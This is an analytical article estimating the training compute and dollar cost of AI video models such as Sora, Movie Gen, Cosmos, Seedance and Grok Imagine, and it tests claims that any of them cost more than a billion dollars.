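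Epoch AI describes Movie Gen's reported compute as slightly under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about three times the count above. Part of the difference could be other work that the reported figure may include. Meta also trained several fine-tuned versions and averaged them, and it built a 7-billion-parameter upscaler, a 13-billion-parameter audio model and variants for editing and personalisation. Repeated forward passes would add more if Meta included them. But the count above covers the main model's entire pre-training, and it's hard to see how these extras could have taken twice as much compute. About 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP seems the better figure for the main video model.

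### How many chips trained Sora?

The most detailed public estimate for the first Sora is in Factorial Funds' *Under The Hood*, a post by an investment firm. Its headline figure is 4,200 to 10,500 H100s for one month. This sounds like an estimate from hardware, but Factorial Funds had no information about OpenAI's cluster. It began with DiT-XL, a published image model that OpenAI's design appeared to build on, and scaled up that model's compute in several steps:

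- DiT-XL has 675 million parameters and took about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train.
- Sora might have 20 billion parameters, which multiplies the compute by 30.
- A larger dataset multiplies it by another 4 to 10.
- A one-minute video at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. Eightfold compression in time leaves 180, each of which costs as much as one image. If half the training samples are videos, the multiplier is about 90.

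The product is 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Factorial Funds then divided this by the number of FLOP one H100 can perform in a month to get the number of chips needed to do the training in a month.

That last division assumes 100 percent utilisation. At a realistic 40 percent, the same compute would require about 10,500 to 26,000 H100s for a month. Applying 40 percent utilisation to the published chip count gives 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well below the compute estimate from which that count was derived.

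The range is also much too narrow. Its 2.5-fold width reflects only the dataset multiplier, while the parameter count and the mix of videos and images are single guesses. The most doubtful step is the factor of 90, which assumes every training video is a full minute long. Sora could generate videos of up to a minute, but that is weak evidence of how long the average training clip was. If the average was ten seconds, the estimate falls sixfold, to between 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But the calculation also leaves out the quadratic growth of attention and any increase in resolution over DiT-XL, both of which would raise the estimate. Factorial Funds calls its estimates highly uncertain.

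Epoch AI estimates that Sora Turbo's training compute was between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundredfold range that seems to reflect the uncertainty better. These are the 10th and 90th percentiles, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside the range. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take three days to reach the low end and nearly ten months to reach the high end.

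### Screening models without benchmarks

For many language models, outsiders can estimate training compute from benchmark scores instead. Epoch AI fits curves that relate scores to known training compute, then uses them to estimate compute for models whose developers haven't disclosed it. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

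Video models have no standard benchmarks of this kind, so Epoch AI compared Sora and Veo with Movie Gen when it placed them above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If a model appeared within a year of Movie Gen and performed worse, Epoch AI assumed it had used less compute and left it out. It believed that its 22 undecided cases, including Kling and Seedance, were below the threshold. The survey does not include Sora 2, which OpenAI released later in 2025.

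The inference that Sora and Veo 2 reached 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP depends on the estimate of Movie Gen's training compute. If Movie Gen's main model took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a model could beat it with twice the compute and still be well short of 10<sup>25</sup>, which would make the inference much weaker.

It isn't clear that Sora was better than *Movie Gen*. When Meta had people compare videos from the two models, *Movie Gen* led by 8 percentage points on overall quality (the share of wins minus the share of losses), with a standard deviation of 5. The comparison was imperfect because OpenAI had chosen which Sora clips to publish, and Meta picked the best of five *Movie Gen* clips for each prompt. Epoch AI may also have meant Sora Turbo, which came out after Meta's test. Still, a threshold judgement shouldn't depend on a preference that reverses from one test to another.

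Meta's fine-tuning shows how much better data can improve a model's output without a larger training run. The fine-tuned model beat the pre-trained version by 35 points on overall quality. The fine-tuning used 512 H100s and a small set of hand-picked videos, so it probably took a tiny part of the total compute. Developers' hardware is sounder evidence of training compute than output quality is, but it shows only that Google and OpenAI could have exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

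### Combining uncertain estimates

Uncertainty about compute is best expressed as a factor, because most errors multiply. "Within a factor of 10" means between a tenth of the estimate and ten times the estimate. Epoch AI labels its entries "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within 10) or "Speculative" (within 31), each with 90 percent probability, so the top of a "Speculative" range is nearly 1,000 times the bottom.

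When an estimate combines several uncertain inputs, multiplying all the low values and then all the high values makes the range too wide. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days as its 10th and 90th percentiles. Multiplying the extremes gives 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours, a 4.6-fold range. But if the two errors are independent, both inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest together. The correct procedure is to take the logarithm of each input's high-to-low ratio, square the logarithms, add them, take the square root and convert the result back to a ratio. This gives a threefold range, about 107 million to 320 million GPU-hours.

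Two separate estimates of the same model's compute can be combined in a similar way. Suppose counting operations gives 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within a factor of 10, and the hardware method gives 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> within a factor of 3. The base-10 logarithms are 24.3 ± 1.0 and 24.9 ± 0.48. Weighting each by one over the square of its uncertainty gives the hardware estimate 4.4 times the weight, and the average is 24.8. The combined estimate is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within a factor of 2.7, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. (For Llama 3.1-70B, Epoch AI took a plain geometric mean, which gives both methods equal weight.)

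This narrowing is legitimate only if the estimates rest on different evidence. Factorial Funds' chip count adds nothing to its FLOP figure, because it is the same estimate in different units. Averaging also doesn't help when two estimates disagree by far more than their stated uncertainties. One of the two Cosmos figures measured something else, and averaging them would have produced a number that the cluster could not have reached.

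Epoch AI's hundredfold range for Sora Turbo's training compute is too wide to show whether the model passed the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold, which is exactly the range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale. But the range does make much higher figures unlikely. For example, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have occupied 80,000 H100s for a year at 40 percent utilisation. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's percentiles imply a chance of about 1 in 200 that the compute was that high. Even if the midpoint were three times too low, the chance would be only about 1 in 40.

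## Turning compute into dollars

Denain and Wu convert training compute into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Running the hardware method in reverse converts FLOP into GPU-hours, and multiplying those by an hourly price gives the cost. At 40 percent utilisation, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 702,000 H100-hours, which costs $1.4 million at $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, Epoch AI's range for Sora Turbo of 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP corresponds to $1.4 million to $140 million.

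The table gives dollar costs for several of the earlier estimates, calculated in the same way. The MAGI-2 cost is calculated for H100s, though Sand.ai may have used other chips.

| Model | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Seaweed-7B | 0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| MAGI-2, pre-training | 0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| Movie Gen, main model | 2.2 million | $4.4 million |
| Cosmos, one 14-billion-parameter model | 4.3 million | $8.6 million |
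| Cosmos, all models | 21.6 million | $43 million |
| Sora Turbo, middle of the range | 7.0 million | $14 million |
| Sora Turbo, top of the range | 70 million | $140 million |

These figures depend heavily on the assumed utilisation and price per GPU-hour. Denain and Wu's estimate of $18 million for Hailuo 02, for example, assumes lower utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At 40 percent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the same number of operations would cost just under $10 million. Post-training can cost even more per operation. Denain and Wu assume no more than 20 percent utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate outputs before anyone can score them.

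### What an H100-hour rents for

H100 rentals have no single market price. On 16 October 2026, an index of completed rentals from specialised cloud companies was $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 at $2.82, based on advertised prices and a survey of contracts. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charges $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to an October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

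For a training run, the contract price is usually the right one to use. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that most rentals by value are privately negotiated contracts, and that AI labs dominate the four- and five-year deals. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices. When demand rises, capacity sells out first, and SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. The price of one-year contracts rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to image and video generation, including Seedance, so the popularity of video models has helped make them more expensive to train. It also cites AI agents and more expensive memory chips, which made some operators postpone new servers.

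The price should also be from the time the model was trained. OpenAI released Sora Turbo in December 2024, and one-year contracts cost $2.15 to $2.45 in the third quarter of that year and $1.90 to $2.10 in the fourth. Two dollars is therefore a reasonable price to use for that model, though perhaps slightly low. At the October 2026 price of $2.74, the same compute would cost $1.9 million to $192 million.

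### What it costs to own one

A company that owns its chips bears depreciation and power costs instead of rent. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) puts a server with eight H100s at $200,000 to $320,000. That is exactly eight times its price for one GPU, so it may leave out some of the surrounding hardware. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives $25,000 to $35,000 for a card without a server. Both companies rent out GPUs, so they benefit if buying looks expensive. Adding 23 percent for networking to the midpoint of GMI Cloud's range gives about $40,000 per chip.

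Energy adds much less to the cost. In its estimate for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 language model, Epoch AI starts with an H100's maximum draw of 700 watts, roughly doubles it to account for other hardware, and adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion. It then assumes average draw is three-quarters of the peak, which gives 1.28 kilowatts per chip. At $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, energy costs $0.10 to $0.26 per H100-hour.

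The total depends on how long the chip stays useful and how much of that time it is in use. If the owner writes off the $40,000 over four years and keeps the chip busy 80 percent of the time, an hour of use costs about $1.59, including 16 cents of energy. The cost falls to $1.01 with six years and 90 percent, and rises to $3.20, more than the current rent, with three years and 50 percent. These figures exclude buildings, repairs, technicians and interest. A 10 percent cost of capital would add about 29 cents an hour in the four-year case.

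Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, and calculated the cost of both renting and owning the chips. Renting at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gave a median of $490 million. Ownership also came to $490 million, counting energy and the run's share of the chips' depreciation, which Epoch estimated from the pace of hardware improvement. Both totals work out to $1.99 per H100-hour, so $2 is a sound conversion for a large run of that period.

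The agreement between the two methods doesn't show that 246 million hours is right, because both start from that figure, which Epoch AI took largely from vague public statements by xAI. The agreement also depends on fairly rapid depreciation. Energy accounts for about $39 million of the total, which leaves about $1.83 an hour for hardware. At that rate, writing off a $40,000 chip would take two and a half years of continuous use.

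Estimates of training cost based on hardware depreciation and energy often differ widely from those based on rental prices. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI, found a twofold gap on average. The choice of method matters less for the trend. In the same study, costs grew 2.4-fold a year when estimated from depreciation and energy, and 2.6-fold when estimated from rental prices.

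Rent rises above the cost of ownership when chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis' index averaged $6.62 in the second half of 2023, far more than any plausible depreciation. A shortage can also lower the cost of ownership while raising rent. As SemiAnalysis points out, higher rents keep old chips profitable for longer, and a longer life means less depreciation per hour. Ownership costs more than rent when chips sit idle or a better generation makes them obsolete early.

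Depreciation better measures what a company with its own data centre spent, while rent better measures what a competitor would have to pay to repeat the run, or the income the owner gave up by not renting out the chips.

### Experiments, failed runs and staff

The shares of R&D compute that Denain and Wu estimate for final runs can be turned into multipliers.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
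|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The multiplier in the last column applies to dollars, not FLOP. A dollar buys fewer operations in experiments than in a final run, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Z.ai's true multiplier is probably higher than the table shows, because the company reported only its fees to outside compute providers, not the cost of hardware it owns.

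MiniMax is the closest match for a video developer, since its Hailuo video models brought in 32.7 percent of its 2025 revenue. Hailuo also explains most of why final training runs make up an unusually high share of MiniMax's R&D compute. Without Hailuo, that share falls to about 12 percent, similar to the other two companies. The 12 percent is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final training runs from the numerator but couldn't remove its experiments from the denominator.

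If video took the same share of MiniMax's R&D compute as of its revenue, video used about $46 million of it. An $18 million final run would be 39 percent of that, which gives a multiplier of only 2.6 for video alone. But Denain and Wu's range for that run goes from 11 percent of the $46 million to more than all of it. A multiplier of 4.4 is a reasonable central guess for a video model, and anything from 2.5 to 10 seems possible.

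A team that already knows what works should need fewer experiments. Ethan He, who led work on Nvidia's Cosmos and then helped build Grok Imagine at xAI, gives an example in the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Video Agent models are next*. Cosmos took about a year, but a few engineers built Grok Imagine's first version in three months, starting without data, a model or the necessary software. He partly credits his earlier experience. He also expects coding models to push compute use up, because they have cut the time needed to prepare a new experiment from weeks to hours. Chips might previously have sat idle during those weeks.

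Cottier and colleagues attribute 29 to 49 percent of development costs to research staff, or another 41 to 96 cents for every dollar spent on hardware and energy. Their estimate is older and covers frontier models in general, drawing on GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Spending on compute has grown enormously since then, so the staff share may now be lower at the largest companies, though it could well be higher at a small video company.

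### Storing and moving the footage

Training video takes up much more storage than the text used to train a language model. He gives the example of a billion clips of five megabytes each, which total five petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Developers usually also store the autoencoder's compressed version of each clip so they don't have to recompute it for every run. He thinks these files are about as large as the originals, puts the total at tens of petabytes, and estimates that storage and transfer cost "a few millions per month", before any GPU costs. He made this estimate on the spot from AWS prices and declined to discuss xAI's own methods, so the figure does not represent xAI's actual spending.

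AWS's standard storage service costs $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 terabytes, $0.022 for the next 450 and $0.021 beyond that, according to Toor, of the storage vendor Cloudian. At those rates, five petabytes cost $105,550 a month, close to the $100,000 that one of the interviewers looked up during the conversation.

He's estimate of "comparable in size" may be too low for high-resolution clips. HunyuanVideo's autoencoder turns five seconds of 720p video into about 7.6 million numbers, or 15 megabytes at two bytes each. That is three times the size of He's clips and would bring the total to 20 petabytes. But even 30 petabytes would cost only about $630,000 a month to store.

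The rest must come from data transfer. Enterprise Storage Forum's *AWS S3 Pricing* lists charges for sending data to the internet, starting at $0.09 per gigabyte and falling to $0.05 beyond 150 terabytes a month. The table is based on the assumption that the developer moves the whole collection out of AWS once a month.

| Data held | Storage per month | One full transfer out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
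| 5 petabytes, original clips only | $0.11 million | $0.25 million | $0.36 million |
| 10 petabytes, compressed files of equal size | $0.21 million | $0.50 million | $0.71 million |
| 20 petabytes, compressed files three times as large | $0.42 million | $1.00 million | $1.42 million |
| 30 petabytes | $0.63 million | $1.50 million | $2.13 million |

Transfer fees can explain He's figure only if tens of petabytes leave AWS every month, or a smaller collection leaves several times a month. He assumes each training run downloads the data once, so a team with several runs a month could reach that figure. The expense is also avoidable. AWS charges nothing for data coming in from the internet, or for data going from storage to its own rented computers in the same region. The worked examples in AWS's *Amazon S3* use $0.02 per gigabyte for transfers between two American regions, or $100,000 for five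 petabytes. A developer with its own data centre could copy the collection once and keep it there. A developer that plans its transfers and holds five to ten petabytes seems more likely to pay under $1 million a month, and large customers may also negotiate discounts.

These bills can still be as large as the cost of the final run. He describes current video models as having about 20 billion active parameters and Cosmos's training data as tens of trillions of visual tokens, which supports the earlier conclusion that Nvidia's 9,000 trillion tokens can't be the number it trained on. With 20 trillion tokens, the 6*ND* rule gives 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about $3.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If attention doubles the compute, the run costs $6.7 million. Ten months at $700,000 a month would cost about the same, $7 million.

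Slow storage also raises the compute bill. If chips sit idle while clips load and utilisation falls from 40 to 30 percent, the same run costs a third more. He recalls that his team put a lot of work into preventing this for Cosmos.

Captioning requires both models and people. Online titles seldom describe what a video shows, so developers have a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, write captions. This is cheap with a small model. A model with 7 billion parameters, processing 2,000 tokens per clip at 10 percent utilisation, would need about 79,000 H100-hours to caption a billion clips, at a cost of less than $160,000. Human captions cost far more per clip. For Cosmos, Nvidia asked its annotators for enough detail that a blind person could picture the video from the text.

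### One model's full budget

Suppose a company spends nine months developing a model with 20 billion active parameters. The final run processes 20 trillion tokens, and attention doubles the arithmetic, for a total of 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The company rents H100s on a one-year contract at $2.50 an hour, which includes energy and is within the $2.10 to $2.70 range that SemiAnalysis listed for April 2026. It reaches 40 percent utilisation. The prices for licences, annotators and staff are illustrative guesses.

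| Expense | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 3.37 million H100-hours | $8.4 million |
| Experiments, failed runs and machine captioning | Final run is 22.6% of R&D compute, as at MiniMax | $28.9 million |
| Storage and transfer | 20 petabytes for nine months, one full transfer out | $4.8 million |
| Human captions and ratings | 500,000 clips, 10 minutes each, $30 an hour | $2.5 million |
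| Footage licences | 50,000 hours of video at $100 an hour | $5.0 million |
| Staff | 40 people at $600,000 a year | $18.0 million |
| Total | | $67.6 million |

The final run is an eighth of the total. Staff make up a third of the combined cost of compute and staff, which is within the range Cottier and colleagues found.

The second line, for experiments and failed runs, is the least certain. Using OpenAI's ratio instead of MiniMax's would raise it to $79 million and the whole project to $118 million. Owning the chips at $1.59 an hour would save about $14 million. Licensing the video could change the total more than either. If the billion clips last five seconds each, they contain 1.4 million hours of video, and licensing all of it at $100 an hour would cost $139 million, more than twice everything else in the budget.

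## Judging claims of more than one billion dollars

At $2 per H100-hour, $1 billion rents 500 million GPU-hours, enough to run 57,000 H100s for a year. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would perform about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is about 700 times the estimate for MAGI-2's pre-training and seven times the top of Epoch AI's range for Sora Turbo.

The threshold depends on the chips and on how well the developer uses them. At 25 percent utilisation, $1 billion buys 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips have about 2.5 times the H100's peak rate, so at $3 an hour and 40 percent utilisation the same money buys about 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

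The table shows roughly what model a developer would have to train to use 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The estimates assume that attention doubles the arithmetic and that an hour of footage is 81 million tokens, the highest of the earlier rates for 720p video.

| Active parameters | Tokens processed | Equivalent footage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 3,000 trillion | 37 million hours |
| 200 billion | 300 trillion | 3.7 million hours |
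| 1 trillion | 60 trillion | 730,000 hours |

The 100 million clips that Nvidia prepared for Cosmos total at most 1.7 million hours. Training can repeat footage, but a model with 20 billion active parameters would have to train on a collection of that size more than 20 times. A model with a trillion active parameters would need less footage, but it would have about 36 times as many active parameters as Sand.ai's flagship, the full MAGI-2, which has 28 billion.

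Ethan He, who helped build Grok Imagine, told Latent Space that training a video model costs about as much as training a medium-sized language model. He was giving a general estimate, not xAI's figures, and he thinks video training may use chips less efficiently. The earlier cost estimate based on his figures was for a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. That training run would need 150 times as many tokens to cost $1 billion.

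### Has anyone made the claim?

No sourced public estimate appears to put the cost of training Veo, Sora 2, Seedance, Kling or Grok Imagine above $1 billion, though a paywalled or Chinese-language report could contain one. The large figures that circulate refer to other things.

The statement that comes closest to a billion-dollar claim about a video model is in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, a translated feature from the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Cheng writes there that training costs "can range from nine- to ten-figure sums in USD". This range is for foundation models in general, though a reader could easily take it for the cost of Seedance 2.0 because it follows a long account of that model. The examples that come after it are language models, and include a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that his company's next model would cost about $1 billion to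 train and the one after that perhaps $10 billion.

The same article contains good evidence that Seedance 2.0 cost far less. ByteDance began investing in its training in December 2025 and put the model into its consumer apps over Lunar New Year in February. Spending $1 billion in 75 days at $2 per GPU-hour would take about 278,000 H100s. Yet the people 36Kr interviewed said that training resources were tight, that Seedance had lower priority than ByteDance's language models, and that it trained on less advanced GPUs than its foreign rivals.

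ByteDance's managers had agreed to train a model with at least 200 billion parameters. How many of those parameters are active is unknown, so the earlier estimates for a closed model of about that size apply, from 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, that compute would cost $0.1 million to $39 million, or at most about 4% of $1 billion.

On Kling, Cheng quotes a former Kuaishou insider who says that building the strongest model takes a "huge" upfront investment, but gives no amount.

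### Sora's $15 million a day

The best-known large figure for a video model is $15 million a day for Sora, or more than $5 billion a year. It comes from the business magazine Forbes, which estimated in late 2025 what OpenAI was paying to generate videos for users of its new Sora app. Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly burning $15M a day to power Sora video app* (2025) and remio's *The Real Sora Cost* give the inputs:

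- Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed that a ten-second clip takes about 40 minutes of GPU time (for example, ten minutes on four GPUs) at just under $2 an hour. That comes to about $1.30 a clip.
- Forbes assumed that a quarter of 4.5 million users made ten videos a day each, or 11.3 million videos in total.
- Multiplying the two gives $14.6 million a day, which Forbes rounded up.

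This cost covers serving but not training, and it may be much too high. According to Dataconomy, people had downloaded the app 4.5 million times by Halloween, and it seems doubtful that a quarter of them made ten videos every day. At 40 GPU-minutes each, 11.3 million videos a day would keep more than 310,000 GPUs busy around the clock. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put xAI's first Colossus cluster at about 230,000 GPUs and considered it the largest single cluster then in full operation, excluding Google's. OpenAI could have spread the work over several sites, but 310,000 GPUs would still be a lot for one new app.

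An analyst at SemiAnalysis called the $1.30 figure "reasonable", and OpenAI declined to comment. Bill Peebles, OpenAI's head of Sora, had called the economics "completely unsustainable". His remark is compatible with a wide range of daily totals, though Dataconomy treats it as apparent confirmation of the reported one.

Sora cost about $1 million a day to operate, according to a later Wall Street Journal report cited in 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*. This figure and the earlier one of $15 million a day could both be right, because use of the app had declined by then and generating a clip may have become cheaper. Over the 208 days between the app's launch and its closure, the total would be $3.1 billion at $15 million a day, but $208 million at $1 million a day.

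Some retellings distinguish the cost of serving from the cost of training. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*, for instance, presents the $5 billion a year as the cost of running the app. A phrase like "the Sora cost", which remio uses throughout, makes the two much easier to confuse.

### The $1.5 billion post and Luma's $900 million

In April 2026 Elon Musk posted a list of seven models in training at Colossus 2, xAI's second large data centre in Memphis. One was Imagine V2, the next version of Grok Imagine. He identified the other six only by their size, from 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters.

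Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2*, a page that collects popular social media posts, shows this list next to a post with the figure "~$1.5+ billion cost". That figure is for the 10-trillion-parameter Grok model, and the post gives no source for it. Neither post gives a price or a parameter count for Imagine V2. The page also values Colossus 2 at $18 billion, so two figures above a billion dollars appear near the name of a video model, but neither is the cost of training that model.

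Luma's $900 million is a funding round. TheWrap's *Luma AI CEO Sees First Film ‘Significantly Aided by AI’* names the Saudi company Humain, the chip maker AMD and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the backers. Companies usually spend such funding over several years, on salaries, serving models and research as well as training. If Luma spent all of it on R&D compute, and put the same share of that spending into final training runs as MiniMax did, those runs would cost about $200 million in total, probably spread over several models.

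The deal also gave Luma access to a 2-gigawatt cluster that Humain plans to complete by 2028. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so a cluster of this size might cost $76 billion. Luma's funding would pay for about 1 percent of it. (Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, also told TheWrap that the next largest cluster is about 1,000 times smaller. That can't be right, since the first Colossus already drew about 300 megawatts.)

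### How 110,000 chips become a billion dollars

Training one video model on 110,000 GB200 chips for four months would take 317 million GPU-hours, which would cost $950 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Another week would bring the total to $1 billion.

Three dollars per GPU-hour is a fair price. Roughly 110,000 of these chips require a 200-megawatt site, which at Epoch AI's rate would cost $7.6 billion to build and $180 million a year to run. If the owner writes off the whole site over four years and keeps the chips busy 80 percent of the time, each GPU-hour costs about $2.70. The calculation's doubtful assumption is that one model used every chip.

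The number of chips comes from Musk's July 2025 reply to a user who had compared Grok's videos with Google's, according to NBC News Clone's *xAI teases Grok video generator*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story. Musk called Grok Imagine an early beta and said xAI's "heavy duty video model will train on the 110k GB200s", which were due to start operating the next month. This was a plan for a later model, and he didn't say how many of the chips it would use at once, or for how long.

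xAI doesn't appear to have reported since then that such a run took place. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026), the launch page for the version it sells to developers, compares quality, speed and price with those of competitors but gives no chips, training compute or training cost.

Others have nevertheless reported the plan as fact. BASENOR, a Tesla accessories shop that also publishes news, says in *Grok Imagine Now Generates Videos* (2026) that the engine behind Grok Imagine was "trained on 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs". It rates its confidence as high, but the only source it lists is a post by Musk from the same day, which it describes as being about video quality.

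The figure of 110,000 GPUs is consistent with the capacity of the whole Colossus 2 site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers there on 22 August 2025 and estimated that these could support roughly 110,000 GB200s. In September they wrote that xAI still had to raise money for the GPUs and that they expected the site to be fully training large models early in 2026. Dataconomy also described the 110,000 GPUs as an addition to xAI's supercomputer, for its AI development in general.

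The first version that He worked on is unlikely to have had a four-month run, because he joined xAI in mid-2025 and his team finished the whole project in three months. A later version could have trained on the cluster for four months, but by April 2026 it would have had to share the GPUs with other models. BASENOR's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026) reports Musk's list of seven models and puts the expanded Colossus complex at about 550,000 GPUs. The table shows how the cost of a four-month run at $3 per GPU-hour changes with the assumed share of those GPUs.

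| Assumption about the model's share | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All of the original 110,000 chips | 110,000 | $950 million |
| A seventh of the original chips | 15,700 | $136 million |
| A seventh of the expanded complex | 78,600 | $679 million |
| A share of the expanded complex in proportion to parameters | 5,200 | $45 million |

The $45 million estimate assumes that Imagine V2 has 200 billion parameters, about the size planned for Seedance 2.0. xAI hasn't published the actual size. Equal shares seem unlikely, because at that size Imagine V2 would be 5 to 50 times smaller than the six language models, and developers usually train larger models on more data. Some of the chips probably also serve users. Tens of millions of dollars therefore seems a better guess than hundreds of millions, but public information doesn't rule out the higher figure.

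### What could really cost a billion

A company could truthfully say that it had spent $1 billion on video if it counted its whole programme over several years. OpenAI is the best candidate. The middle of the range for Sora Turbo corresponds to a final run of $14 million. At OpenAI's ratio of R&D compute to final runs, the research behind it would have cost about $146 million in 2024. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If spending on video research grew at the same rate, it was about $440 million in 2025, for a two-year total of about $580 million. Adding the cost of staff, footage, work on the first Sora before 2024 and the months before the shutdown in 2026 could bring the total close to $1 billion.

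The total can also be estimated from OpenAI's overall R&D compute spending, which was about $5 billion in 2024 and would be $15 billion in 2025 if it tripled. Video would have needed only 5 percent of the combined $20 billion to reach $1 billion, but OpenAI has not published video's share. Epoch AI also warns that the 2024 spending figures are not completely reliable because they come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter.

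ByteDance's programme shows how costs can build up outside the final run. According to Cheng, it had two separate teams training video models until the end of 2024, and one of them started with an architecture that ByteDance later abandoned. Seedance 1.0 and 1.5 then failed to catch up with Kling. For version 2.0, the company bought large amounts of film and television footage, and more than 1,000 people evaluate data for Seedance alone. If each evaluator costs $40,000 a year, which is only a guess, the team costs about as much per year as the highest estimate above for the final run. ByteDance would still need much more spending of this kind to reach a billion dollars.

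Spending on video training could also reach $1 billion within a general model trained on text, images and video together. Amodei's forecast suggests that general models can cost billions of dollars. If one cost $3 billion and a third of its training compute went to video, video's share would be $1 billion.

There are several defensible ways to divide such a bill. Dividing by compute gives $1 billion here. Another way is to estimate what a separate video model of the same quality would have cost, which might be much less. He argues in the Latent Space interview that video models get most of their intelligence from language models. If he is right, some of the money spent on text also paid for better video, and video's fair share is more than a third. A claim about a general model therefore means little without the rule used to divide the cost.

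The largest AI companies could afford these sums, but that is no evidence that they spent them on video. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, or $1 billion about every nine days.

### Checking a new claim

1. Find the first person who gave the figure, and the date. Ten articles that repeat Forbes are still one estimate.
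2. Establish what that person counted. A cost per day or per clip is almost always a serving cost, and the price of a data centre or the size of a funding round isn't the cost of any one model.
3. If the figure starts from a number of chips, look for the model's share of them and the length of the run. Check whether the statement describes a plan or a finished run.
4. Convert the dollars into chips. At $2 an hour, $1 billion buys about 21 million H100-days, so a 90-day run would need more than 230,000 H100s.
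5. Convert the dollars into tokens. Divide 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by six times the active parameters and then by the attention factor, and consider whether the developer could have had that much footage.
6. If the model also handles text, ask how the claimant divided the bill.

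## How training loss falls as compute grows

One billion dollars rents enough H100 time for about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The most direct measure of what such compute achieves is validation loss, the model's average prediction error on data held out from training. To predict it, researchers fit a scaling law through the lowest losses that a family of small models reaches at each level of compute:

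*L*(*C*) = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

*C* is the training compute. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. It is above zero because many different pairs of clip and noise array can produce the same mixture, and even a perfect network can only predict the average of the answers that fit. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models from the video company Luma, works out the two extreme cases. The network can't infer the noise from an intact picture, or the picture from pure noise, so training can't remove the error in either case.

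The other term, *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>, is the reducible loss. *A* sets its size and depends on the units of compute, while the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. With α = 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 0.794, which removes about 21 percent of it. The next tenfold increase removes 21 percent of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes a thousand times the compute, since 0.794<sup>3</sup> = 0.50.

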